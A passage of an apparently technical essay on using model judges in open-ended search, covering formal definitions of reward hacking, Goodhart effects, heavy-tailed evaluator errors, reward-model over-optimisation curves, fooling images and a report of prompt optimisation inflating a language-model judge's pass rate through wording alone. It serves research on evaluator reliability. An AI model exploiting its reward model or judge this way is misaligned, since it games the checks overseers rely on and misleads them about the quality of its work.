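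### How these judges compare with the 2024 conditions

Each of these systems has something resembling novelty, and two have something resembling learnability, but none checks either inequality.

| System | Closest thing to novelty | Closest thing to learnability |
|---|---|---|
| OMNI | The model finds the task different from those the agent does well | The agent's success rate on the task is changing |
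| OMNI-EPIC | The model finds the task new compared with its neighbours in the archive | An agent learns to solve the task |
| Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback | The text is of a kind that the archive lacks | None |
| ASAL | The frame is far from every earlier frame in CLIP's space | None |
| ASAL with targets from Gemma-3 | The model proposes a new target | None |

All of them test for novelty by checking whether an artifact differs from earlier ones. The 2024 condition requires later artifacts to become increasingly hard to predict for an observer whose knowledge stopped at some point, and a steady supply of moderately different artifacts does not necessarily meet it.

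The gap is wider for learnability. In OMNI, an agent gets better at a task by practising it, whereas the definition requires that earlier artifacts make a later one easier to predict before the observer has seen it. Hughes and colleagues draw this distinction when they discuss an earlier proposal for generating training environments, in which learnability is a property of a single environment, not of the sequence. OMNI-EPIC is closer to the definition than the others because its agents start each task with a policy from a similar task. If agents with a longer history learned a given task faster, that would be evidence of something like learnability. The number of solved tasks doesn't provide that evidence, since the tasks change along with the agents.

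A direct check would not be hard to run on an archive of texts. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can serve as the definition's statistical model. A researcher could give it the first 20 tasks from an OMNI-EPIC archive, record its log loss on task 60, and repeat the measurement with the first 40. Learnability requires a lower loss the second time. Novelty requires that, given only the first 20, some task after the 60th has a higher loss than task 60. The losses would partly reflect wording, and a drifting style could pass the test just as the flickering lamp does. But the check would at least test the two conditions, on an archive that was not selected to pass it.

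## What it would mean for an observer to be unexploitable

All the judges described above make mistakes, but a mistake alone does not make an observer exploitable. If an observer rates every picture two points too high, a search that follows its scores will still keep the best pictures. An observer becomes exploitable when a worse artifact can get a higher score than a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines this condition exactly for reinforcement learning and proves that it is very hard to avoid.

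### When a proxy reward is hackable

Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the reward it earns from a proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

J₂(π′) > J₂(π) and J₁(π′) < J₁(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The definition applies even if no training run would make this switch. Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict test because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

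In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Although it ignores the kitchen, it never scores one set of clean rooms above another set that is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more to the owner.

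However, the first proxy is safe only because the robot has eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If the robot could also act at random, the proxy would rank some policies above better ones. For example, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

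The reasoning is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one. Any other policy is worth the same as some such gamble. Suppose π is worth the same as a gamble with a 40% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but one with a 60% chance under the proxy. Then a gamble with a 50% chance is better than π under the true reward but worse under the proxy. To avoid this, each policy must be worth the same gamble under both reward functions, which makes the two functions equivalent. The proof is harder for policies that make a new random choice in each situation, but the conclusion is the same.

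The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies, where some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent, provided one condition holds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem. If each policy is plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a single line. When they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, reverse that order or tie them all, so every proxy is equivalent, hackable or trivial. The corrected theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that training a model would produce one.

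### From policies to artifacts

The definition carries over to an observer of artifacts. Let s(x | h) be the score the observer gives to artifact x when the archive is h, and let v(x | h) be the intended judgement. The observer is exploitable if the search can reach an archive h and two artifacts x and y such that:

s(y | h) > s(x | h) and v(y | h) < v(x | h)

The archive appears in both because a near-copy of an existing picture may deserve a lower rating than the original did.

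Here is an invented case with three artifacts and a fixed archive:

| Choice | True value | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| A or C, by the toss of a fair coin | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The observer overrates B but still ranks the three artifacts correctly. An even mix of A and C has a true value of 1.5, compared with 1 for B, but the observer scores the mix at 1.5 and B at 2. The same error occurs for any mix in which the chance of C is between one third and two thirds.

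A search that picks single artifacts compares B with A or with C, never with a mix, and the observer gets both comparisons right. Any two artifacts might be the last two candidates, so the observer has to get every pair right, but the size of the gap between their scores doesn't matter. Ties are also allowed, so an observer that gives everything the same score is unexploitable, though useless.

Ranking artifacts correctly is no longer enough when the search selects whatever produces them. For example, fine-tuning a task generator on the observer's scores compares averages, so it would favor a generator that always produces B over one that produces A and C equally often. The same error occurs without randomness if a program compares batches by their total score. Two copies of B get 4 and a batch of one A and one C gets 3, although their true values are 2 and 3.

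Scores are safe to average or total only if they equal the true values apart from a change of scale and starting point. Scores of 10, 12 and 16 for A, B and C would meet this requirement. It is demanding, and it assumes that the intended judgement includes how much more interesting one item is than another. If people can only rank C above B and B above A, there may be no fact about whether B is better than an even chance of A or C.

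### Bounded loss at a given search pressure

Perfect agreement in ranking is a demanding standard for a trained model. A weaker standard allows mistakes, provided that the loss they cause to a search of a given strength is bounded.

The simplest guarantee is a limit on the observer's error. If its score is never off by more than half a point, an artifact that scores higher than another can be worse by at most one point, however hard the search selects. But the limit must hold for every artifact the search can reach. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports that in many realistic cases a proxy's error can be arbitrarily large in some situations.

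They start instead from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, and require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate under that policy. They call the proxy hackable if fully optimising it yields less true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when cars behave like human drivers. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes cars block the entrances to a highway, so traffic on the highway moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

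For single artifacts, the base is whatever the program produces before selection. Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem then becomes:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

r is the correlation between score and true value in the base. Both gains are changes in the average, measured in standard deviations of the base. The last term, χ², measures how far selection moves the output away from the base. If the program picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q, χ² is 1/q − 1. The table applies the theorem to an observer with r = 0.9 and scores that follow a bell curve.

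| Share kept | Average score gain | χ² | Guaranteed change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 9 | At least +0.5 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 99 | At least −1.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 999 | At least −11.6 |

Mild selection is certain to help, but even with a correlation as high as 0.9, the worst-case guarantee soon becomes useless as selection gets stronger. If score and true value had a joint normal distribution, the top 1% by score would average 2.4 standard deviations above the base in true value. A designer can't tell from the correlation alone which of these outcomes to expect.

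Jessica Taylor calls picking at random from the top share "quantilization" and proposes it as a safer alternative to maximising. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarises her guarantee. Choosing from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected cost of choosing from the base, because keeping a tenth of the candidates makes each of them at most ten times as likely to be chosen. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

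An open-ended search selects repeatedly, and each round starts from what the last one kept. After three rounds of keeping the top 10%, an artifact could be 1,000 times as likely as without selection. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on the choice of base distribution.

An observer's errors also grow when it judges an artifact by what it will lead to, which it must do to recognise a stepping stone. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies errors in a model of what follows from each action. It calls such a model ε-exploitable if one policy can beat another by more than ε under the model but lose to it by more than ε in reality. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and the model's probabilities are off by at most δ, the model is not ε-exploitable as long as the horizon, roughly the number of steps that count, is below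 √(ε/δ). With an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.01, that allows about 10 steps. Extending the guarantee to 100 steps would require a model a hundred times as accurate.

### No exploit that limited computation can find

An observer could be safe in practice even if exploits exist, provided they are too hard to find. Similarly, anyone with enough time can open a combination lock by trying every combination, but the lock is still useful because thieves don't have that long.

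*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats the danger this way when it discusses models that oversee other models. The factors it lists as making an exploit more likely include having more computation to develop one and rewarding the main system for the overseer's approval. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, meets a similar standard against bettors with limited computation.

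A claim that an observer meets this standard has to specify the search method as well as the number of candidates the search can try. Suppose one artifact in a billion fools the observer. A search that tries 1,000 candidates at random has about a one in a million chance of finding one. But a search that modifies near misses, or uses the observer's internal calculations to see which changes raise the score, might find one in the same number of attempts.

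### Exploits that get corrected in time

A designer might also accept that the search will find exploits, so long as somebody fixes each one before it does much harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to repair a proxy reward, and proves that a policy optimised for the repaired reward scores at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. A repaired proxy can meet this standard and still fail Skalse and colleagues' test, because it may still contain inversions.

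"In time" also needs a definition. It could mean that the total loss over a run stays below a limit, or that the average loss per artifact shrinks towards zero. An exploit can also keep affecting an archive after the observer has been corrected. If the observer stops overrating static after 100 rounds, pictures bred from static during those rounds may still be in the archive, and they may no longer look much like static. Correcting the observer would then have to include judging the archive again.

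*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes placing the audit for reward hacking inside the search loop, so that the evaluator becomes more reliable as the search proceeds. This shortens the delay, but the audit still has to detect exploits that the evaluator missed.

### Is a model observer just another objective?

The older argument against written objectives might seem to apply to any trained observer as well. Put as a general argument, it has three premises:

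1. A search that selects by an observer's score optimises that score.
2. A learned score departs from the intended judgement somewhere within the search's reach.
3. The search finds those places.

If all three are true, the observer is exploitable and the search will exploit it. Each premise is open to challenge.

#### Does selection by score optimise the score?

A program can use a threshold, as OMNI did, so that a task gains nothing by being more than acceptable. The observer also has less to get right, because only mistakes that put a task on the wrong side of the threshold matter. If only task C passes, it doesn't matter how the observer would have ranked A and B.

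But a threshold doesn't remove search pressure if the program keeps generating candidates until one passes. An observer that accepts every good proposal and 4% of dull ones does well when half of all proposals are good. If only one in 1,000 is good, it accepts about 40 dull proposals for each good one. Good proposals might well become this rare once a search has used up the obvious ideas.

Training the generator on the verdicts reintroduces maximisation, because the generator now gets more reward by passing more often. In the A, B, C example, a generator that produces C one time in ten and A otherwise passes 10% of the time, while one that always produces B never passes. Training therefore favours the first, even though its average true value is 0.3 and the second's is 1. So the threshold works well for filtering a modest number of independent proposals, but poorly against a program that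 learns what gets through.

#### Does the score depart from the intended judgement within reach?

There are general arguments that a learned observer must be exploitable. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) claim to prove that any optimised agent will put too little effort into the dimensions of quality its evaluation leaves out. Their proof relies on five axioms, including that quality has many dimensions and that evaluation is finite. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that misspecified objectives are inevitable in practice, because designers omit features that matter. Even if an observer has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting each pair of artifacts wrong, independently, it has about a 39% chance of making at least one mistake across the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 artifacts.

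None of this shows how bad the mistakes are, or that a particular search can reach them. A designer can restrict what the search can produce, as ASAL's simple cellular worlds ruled out slideshows of photographs. Skalse and colleagues' result for finite sets also means that an imperfect proxy can be safe when the set of options is small enough. But an open-ended system is supposed to keep adding options, and each addition creates new pairs that the observer could misjudge.

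Another reply is that the observer may itself be the intended judge, which the 2024 definition permits. If the aim is to produce what a certain model rates as interesting, the model's rating can't differ from the intended judgement, because they are the same thing. Schmidhuber's compressor is one such judge, so the machine that keeps revealing encryption keys doesn't exploit it.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) finds both kinds of observer among existing exploring agents. Some define interestingness relative to the agent and its history, while others take it from a foundation model. The paper notes that neither kind checks the result against what people select. This matters mainly for the second kind, which uses the model as a stand-in for people.

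So the reply is valid, but it makes the observer unexploitable by definition and gives people no reason to value what the search produces. Hughes and colleagues expect that a superhuman system, with fewer limits on memory, might still judge itself open-ended after humans had stopped finding it so. They say human observers must take precedence for safety purposes.

Calling a model the true judge doesn't always settle what people intended, either. In their experiments on language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They didn't train a policy directly on the larger model because they had found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack it too. A policy can't hack a reward that is true by definition, so they evidently still had some further standard in mind.

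The same question arises when a person judges for themselves. Someone might pick a striking picture immediately and find it empty a day later. The search has done well if it was meant to satisfy their first reaction. If it was meant to satisfy their considered opinion, it has exploited the difference between the two.

#### Does the search find the errors?

*Goodhart's Curse* presents Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that optimising a proxy selects for cases where the proxy exceeds the true value. Choosing the highest score favours overrated artifacts as well as good ones. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* calls the resulting loss an "overfitting tax". The paper compares the evaluator's score to a model's performance on its training data, and true quality to performance on a test set not used in the search.

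Suppose an observer gives one artifact in 10,000 a score so inflated that it beats every artifact whose score isn't inflated. With the same observer, the chance that an inflated score comes out on top is about 1% in a search of 100 artifacts, 63% in a search of 10,000, and over 99% in a search of 50,000.

However, the premise holds only if the observer mistakenly scores some artifacts above the best honest ones. If its worst mistakes are to underrate good work, selection will miss that work but won't favour bad work. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is too strict here, because it treats overrating and underrating alike. A dishwashing robot could in theory score badly at washing dishes while solving climate change, which would make its reward hackable, but it is very unlikely to find that policy. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

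A designer can also stop optimising early. *Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that optimisation needs a limit, but argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so the limit would have to be a cautious guess or rest on measurements of over-optimisation in similar models. A search meant to run forever can't have a limit on its total number of candidates, and a limit on each round doesn't stop optimisation pressure from accumulating across rounds.

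## A fixed model observer under search pressure

Almost any imperfect observer is exploitable under Skalse and colleagues' strict test, but a search that uses one may still find good artifacts. Their quality depends on the size of the observer's errors, and above all on how often it makes very large ones.

### The best of 1,000

Suppose a program generates 1,000 artifacts whose true values follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The observer's score for each artifact is its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The program keeps the artifact with the highest score.

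The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score is 3.24 × √2 = 4.58 on average. True values and errors have the same variance, so each contributes half of the winning score on average, and the winner's expected true value is 2.29.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Best true value available |
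|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The winner is worth only half its score, and a perfect observer would have found something better. But at 2.29, it is still better than about 99% of the candidates, and searching harder keeps improving the result.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors. If true values and errors both average zero, the expected true value is the score multiplied by Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)). If the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of the true values, the highest-scoring of 1,000 artifacts would have an average score of 10.25 and an average true value of 1.03. Even with an observer this inaccurate, a higher score still means a better artifact on average.

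### Errors with a heavy tail

In a standard normal distribution, an error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. Suppose instead that the observer overrates every artifact by at least 1 point, and that the chance of overrating it by more than x points is 1/x². Then one artifact in 100 is overrated by more than 10 points, and one in 10,000 by more than 100.

With heavy-tailed errors, the winner of 1,000 candidates has an expected true value of about 0.08, and the winner of a million about 0.003. Searching more candidates makes the result worse, and in the limit the winner is no better than an artifact picked at random. If errors are normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value near 5 and an error near 5, because a single draw of 10 is very rare. If errors are heavy-tailed, the same score is far more likely to come from one huge error.

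*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields no gain in true value. If errors are independent and their tail is light enough, harder selection raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper limit.

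Developers of language models often try to contain such errors by limiting the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model's output distribution from the original. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL divergence can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can raise its average score by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score.

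In the example above, one output in a million is overrated by more than 1,000 points. If training raises the share of such outputs to 1%, the average score goes up by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. The model could instead produce outputs overrated by more than a million points, once in every 100,000 attempts. This also adds at least 10 points to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. Nearly all the outputs are the same as before, so the average true value hardly changes.

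Kwa and colleagues tested whether real observers have errors like this, using two reward models, which are trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of its scores for random strings of text was harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on text that the chat model would almost never write.

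These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the researchers measured scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues' hopeful result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they doubt that real errors are. If the artifacts that an observer overrates most are worse than average, selecting for high scores can be worse than not selecting at all.

A designer can remove the heavy tail by limiting the score to a fixed range, such as 1 to 5. An overrated artifact can then tie with the best ones but not outscore them. But if good artifacts are rare, most of the top-rated ones may still be overrated, as with a pass mark, and a longer search doesn't improve that proportion.

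### Fooling images and the Innovation Engine

The example of a judge that overrates grey static has a real counterpart. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to get high confidence scores from a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Some of the resulting images looked like static, but the network was over 99% confident that they showed familiar objects.

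The search used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, with one cell for each category and the network's confidence as the score. A mutated image could replace the image in any category's cell, not just the one in its parent's cell.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. When evolution changed pixels independently, the network's median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 generations, although images in 45 categories reached 99%. When evolution used Picbreeder's encoding, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition, the median was 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence in natural photographs. The researchers had hoped to produce recognisable images, but they judged that people who didn't know the intended category would not recognise most of these images.

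The images often contained a feature that distinguished their category from the others. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated such a feature. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the repetition had increased it.

Their leading explanation is that the network had learned only to tell categories apart, and training had never required it to detect whether an image looked like a photograph of anything. It could therefore assign high confidence to images far from its training images, as long as they were on the right side of the boundaries between categories.

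The Innovation Engine, developed by the same three researchers, used nearly the same method to make art. Lehman, Risi and Clune describe it in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, which extends the work. The engine combined MAP-Elites and Picbreeder's encoding with a network that recognised 1,000 categories, and maximised the network's confidence. Many of the images resembled creative depictions of real objects. A competitive university art show accepted the work and gave it an award.

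So the difference comes partly from the encoding and partly from how people chose and judged the images, not from a better observer. The encoding made coherent shapes much more likely than static, but it also produced most of the fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues submitted some of those that resembled their categories to an art competition, which displayed them. A viewer who must name the object unaided will reject a picture of orange and blue texture, but somebody who sees the title "starfish" may find the same picture clever. The researchers could also show only the best images. The network was a poor substitute for a viewer naming the object unaided, but it was a useful source of candidates for people to judge with a title.

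The extension to 3D objects made the network harder to fool. The program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidences, so an object that looked right from only one side scored badly. In each of 20 questions, 23 people ranked three objects by how closely they resembled a named category. For that category, the network gave one object a high confidence score and another a moderate one, while the third object belonged to a different category. People's rankings generally agreed with the network's, and the object from the different category never came first overall.

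This is good evidence that the network's confidence correlates with resemblance, but the participants knew the category, and the questions covered only categories in which the search had succeeded. Features unrelated to the object also raised the network's confidence. For example, letting the background colour evolve increased it significantly, perhaps because a fish is easier to recognise against blue.

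### Over-optimisation curves

An observer can also help a search at first and harm it later. Gao and colleagues measured this for reward models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

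Let R be the gain in gold score and d the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that fitted best were:

- Picking the best of n responses: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and on the method.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 when picking the best of n candidates. The gain then peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence, d², is log n − (n − 1)/n for this method, so the gain peaks at about 150 candidates and would return to zero at about 24 million. The gain falls more slowly in the second formula because that formula depends on the logarithm of d.

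Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. If the proxies' errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score should never fall as the proxy score rises. It did fall, so either the errors did not meet those conditions or some other mechanism was involved.

These curves come from models of the GPT-3 generation, and the judge that stood in for people was also a small model by today's standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended them to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of responses, a familiar source of inflated scores, did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

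Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

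This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to distinguish the two. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain from a simple model:

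gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true values, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, carry no information about any others. The search can therefore do no better than find the best relevant response among those compared, and the largest of N normal draws grows only as √(2 log N).

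Adding data therefore raises the limit very slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, an observer with 1,000 comparisons would need several trillion to double its limit. The theory does not account for a real reward model's ability to generalise from the responses it has seen to similar ones, but the measured peaks still had the predicted shape. The experiments also used a gold model instead of people, and they selected among existing responses without training the model that wrote them.

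For an open-ended search, the second term matters most. A fixed observer has learned from a fixed number of comparisons, so in this model it can recognise only a limited amount of improvement. The best available artifact may keep getting better as the search continues, but the observer can't reliably pick it out.

### A judge tuned on too few examples

A designer also has to check an observer's reliability before using it, and the usual test can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts to score higher with a language-model judge. One judge rated software quality on a five-point scale. After tuning on 15 code directories, it agreed exactly with the reference ratings 80% of the time, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54.

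If the 15 are the same ones that senior engineers rated, the judge matched the reference ratings on 12 of them and on only 16 of the other 39, or about 41%. But people rated only those 15. The reference ratings for the rest came from another model, tuned until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, so some of the drop may reflect differences between that model and the engineers. The comparison still shows that agreement on a small tuning set is weak evidence of agreement elsewhere.

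Four rounds of revising the judge's instructions did not improve agreement on the full set, which went from 46.3% to 42.6%. Keeping the same criteria but asking the judge to write its reasons before its rating then raised agreement to the final 51.9%.

The judge's errors also had a consistent direction. For robustness, it gave 4 out of 5 to a program that would eventually run out of memory and crash, and it praised the code as idiomatic and conventionally named. An engineer gave the same program 1. A search can exploit errors like this more easily than random ones, because tidy names are easier to produce than robust code.

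A different judge in the same report checked whether an agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. After the optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but only the wording of the explanations had changed, and the agent was no better at finding defects. This failure was large, but the report is one engineer's account of mostly small test suites, so it can't establish how common such failures are. People can also attack language-model judges deliberately, which is a harder test than a search that finds errors by chance.

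### Does a search for variety find more errors?

A single artifact that the observer overrates can mislead a search for one optimum, whereas a search for variety keeps many artifacts and so can accumulate many such errors.

With a million candidates from the best-of-1,000 example, a search for the single highest score returns one artifact, overrated by 3.44 on average. A grid that divides the same candidates evenly among 1,000 cells returns the best of the 1,000 candidates in each cell, and these artifacts are overrated by 2.29 on average. The grid contains far more error in total but less per artifact, because the search pressure in each cell is lower.

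The grid does relatively better if large errors are rare, as with the observer that gives one artifact in 10,000 an unbeatably inflated score. A million candidates will include about 100 of these artifacts, and the search for a single optimum will almost certainly return one. In the grid, they will fill about 95 cells. That is many more errors than the single-optimum search returns, but about 90% of the grid's cells will be unaffected.

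This assumes that errors occur independently in each cell, but an evolutionary search can copy an image that fools the observer from one cell to another. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the images that scored best for three kinds of lizard closely resembled each other, and so did those for three kinds of small dog. Separate runs found different images for the same categories, so the network had many distinct weaknesses in each category. A longer search for variety would presumably have found more.

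Nguyen and colleagues offer the only direct comparison here, remarking that their results were the same when they evolved images for one category at a time. They did not publish the data, and the remark concerns whether evolution can fool the network, not how many different ways it finds to do so. A search for variety also favors artifacts unlike the observer's training data, on which the observer is usually less reliable. A grid with fixed cells limits this drift, but a search that keeps adding new kinds of artifact does not.

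### Ensembles, uncertainty penalties and limits on optimisation

The simplest protection is to average several observers. With three observers whose errors are independent, the winner of 1,000 would be worth 2.81 instead of 2.29. But observers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, three observers give 2.51, and adding more can't raise that above 2.65.

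Nguyen and colleagues found that the errors of image networks only partly overlap. Two networks that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved to fool one of them. Both were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6%. Two networks of different designs gave the same label to about 19%.

They then evolved images against the average confidence of three networks, two of which had very similar designs. After 4,000 generations, the search had still found fooling images for 231 of the 1,000 categories, with average confidence of at least 90%. Median confidence was 65%, compared with 88% for a single network after 5,000 generations. The ensemble apparently made the search harder but did not prevent it from succeeding. Later work on reward models suggests the same. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles or pessimistic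 scoring reduced over-optimisation, including one whose title says that ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking.

Pessimistic scoring lowers an artifact's score when the observer's estimate is uncertain. Suppose the observer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar artifacts and 2 on unfamiliar ones. By the rule for normal errors, a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 3.2 for a familiar artifact but only 0.8 for an unfamiliar one. A search that corrects for this will rank a familiar artifact with a score of 1.1 above an unfamiliar one with a score of 4.

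That is the right choice for getting the best artifact now, but a search that always makes it will rarely try anything new. The penalty is also only as good as the uncertainty estimate it uses. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier theory shows that pessimism can succeed where ordinary training on comparisons fails, if the data cover the relevant responses well enough, but an open-ended search is supposed to produce artifacts that the data do not cover.

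The remaining option is to limit the search. Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning and found that it worked like stopping early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A limit can thus keep a search from going past the point where the gold score peaks, but it doesn't raise that peak. With heavy-tailed errors, even a tight limit may not preserve any gain.

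Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is a useful scaling rule, but it doesn't give a designer a precise limit. For 300,000 comparisons, with every response relevant to every prompt, the gain they can guarantee stops growing at a KL divergence of about 6.7, and their upper limit on the gain stops growing at about 13.3. Picking the best of n candidates reaches these divergences when n is about 2,000 and 1.6 million, respectively. A search that runs indefinitely will eventually pass both unless the observer receives new comparisons.

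## An observer that keeps learning

A fixed observer has only the comparisons it started with, but a designer can keep training an observer on the artifacts the search produces. Hughes and colleagues think open-ended systems need something like this. They call open-endedness "fundamentally an experiential process" because a system's artifacts stay novel and learnable only if the system adapts to what it has already produced and to how its observer's beliefs have changed.

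Updating repairs some of the observer's faults. If a search finds that checkerboards surprise the observer, it will produce more of them. But once the observer's model has trained on a few hundred checkerboards, it predicts them easily, and the search has to find something else. Mathematicians have proved guarantees for this kind of learning, in which the observer gets better at prediction, and some of them hold even against an opponent who is trying to defeat the observer. These guarantees are about prediction, and don't by themselves protect the observer's judgement of what is interesting.

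### Forecasting without regret

Imagine an observer that must forecast each artifact before seeing it, with the help of 16 forecasters of unknown quality. Its regret after n artifacts is how much worse it has done than the forecaster that turns out to have been the best:

regret(n) = (observer's total loss) − (best forecaster's total loss)

A no-regret method has regret per artifact that shrinks to zero whatever the artifacts are. With log loss, the observer can easily achieve this by mixing the forecasters' predictions. It starts by giving the 16 forecasters equal weight, then raises the weight of each one that assigned a high probability to what happened. The mixture gives the whole sequence at least 1/16 of the probability that the best forecaster gave it, so its total loss is at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits higher than the best forecaster's, however long the sequence. After 1,000 artifacts,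 that is at most 0.004 bits per artifact.

For other losses between 0 and 1, the observer can choose a forecaster at random to follow for each artifact, with weights that fall exponentially as a forecaster's losses accumulate. If the weights fall at the right rate, the expected regret with N forecasters after n artifacts is at most √(n ln N / 2). For 16 forecasters and 1,000 artifacts, that is about 37 points in total, or 0.037 per artifact. After 100,000 artifacts, it is below 0.004 per artifact. The bound holds even if an adversary who has studied the method chooses every artifact, provided the adversary can't foresee the random choices.

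Hughes and colleagues mention Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a method from this family, as a way to build an observer. At each step, the method picks the model that would have done best so far, with a penalty that keeps it from overreacting to the latest data.

Regret measures an observer only relative to the forecasters, so if all 16 are useless, a useless observer can still have no regret. The comparison also takes the artifacts as given. If the observer had followed forecaster 7 from the start, a search that reacts to its observer might have produced quite different artifacts, and ordinary regret does not account for this. That hardly matters for an observer that only measures, but it matters for one that selects, because its selections influence everything it later sees.

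### Seeking information without chasing noise

An observer that selects artifacts also needs a reason to prefer one to another. Laurent Orseau proposed one in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), which describes an agent whose only aim is to find out what kind of environment it is in. The agent starts with a list of possible environments and seeks observations it considers improbable. This works well if every environment on the list is deterministic, because each surprising observation then rules out the environments that predicted something else.

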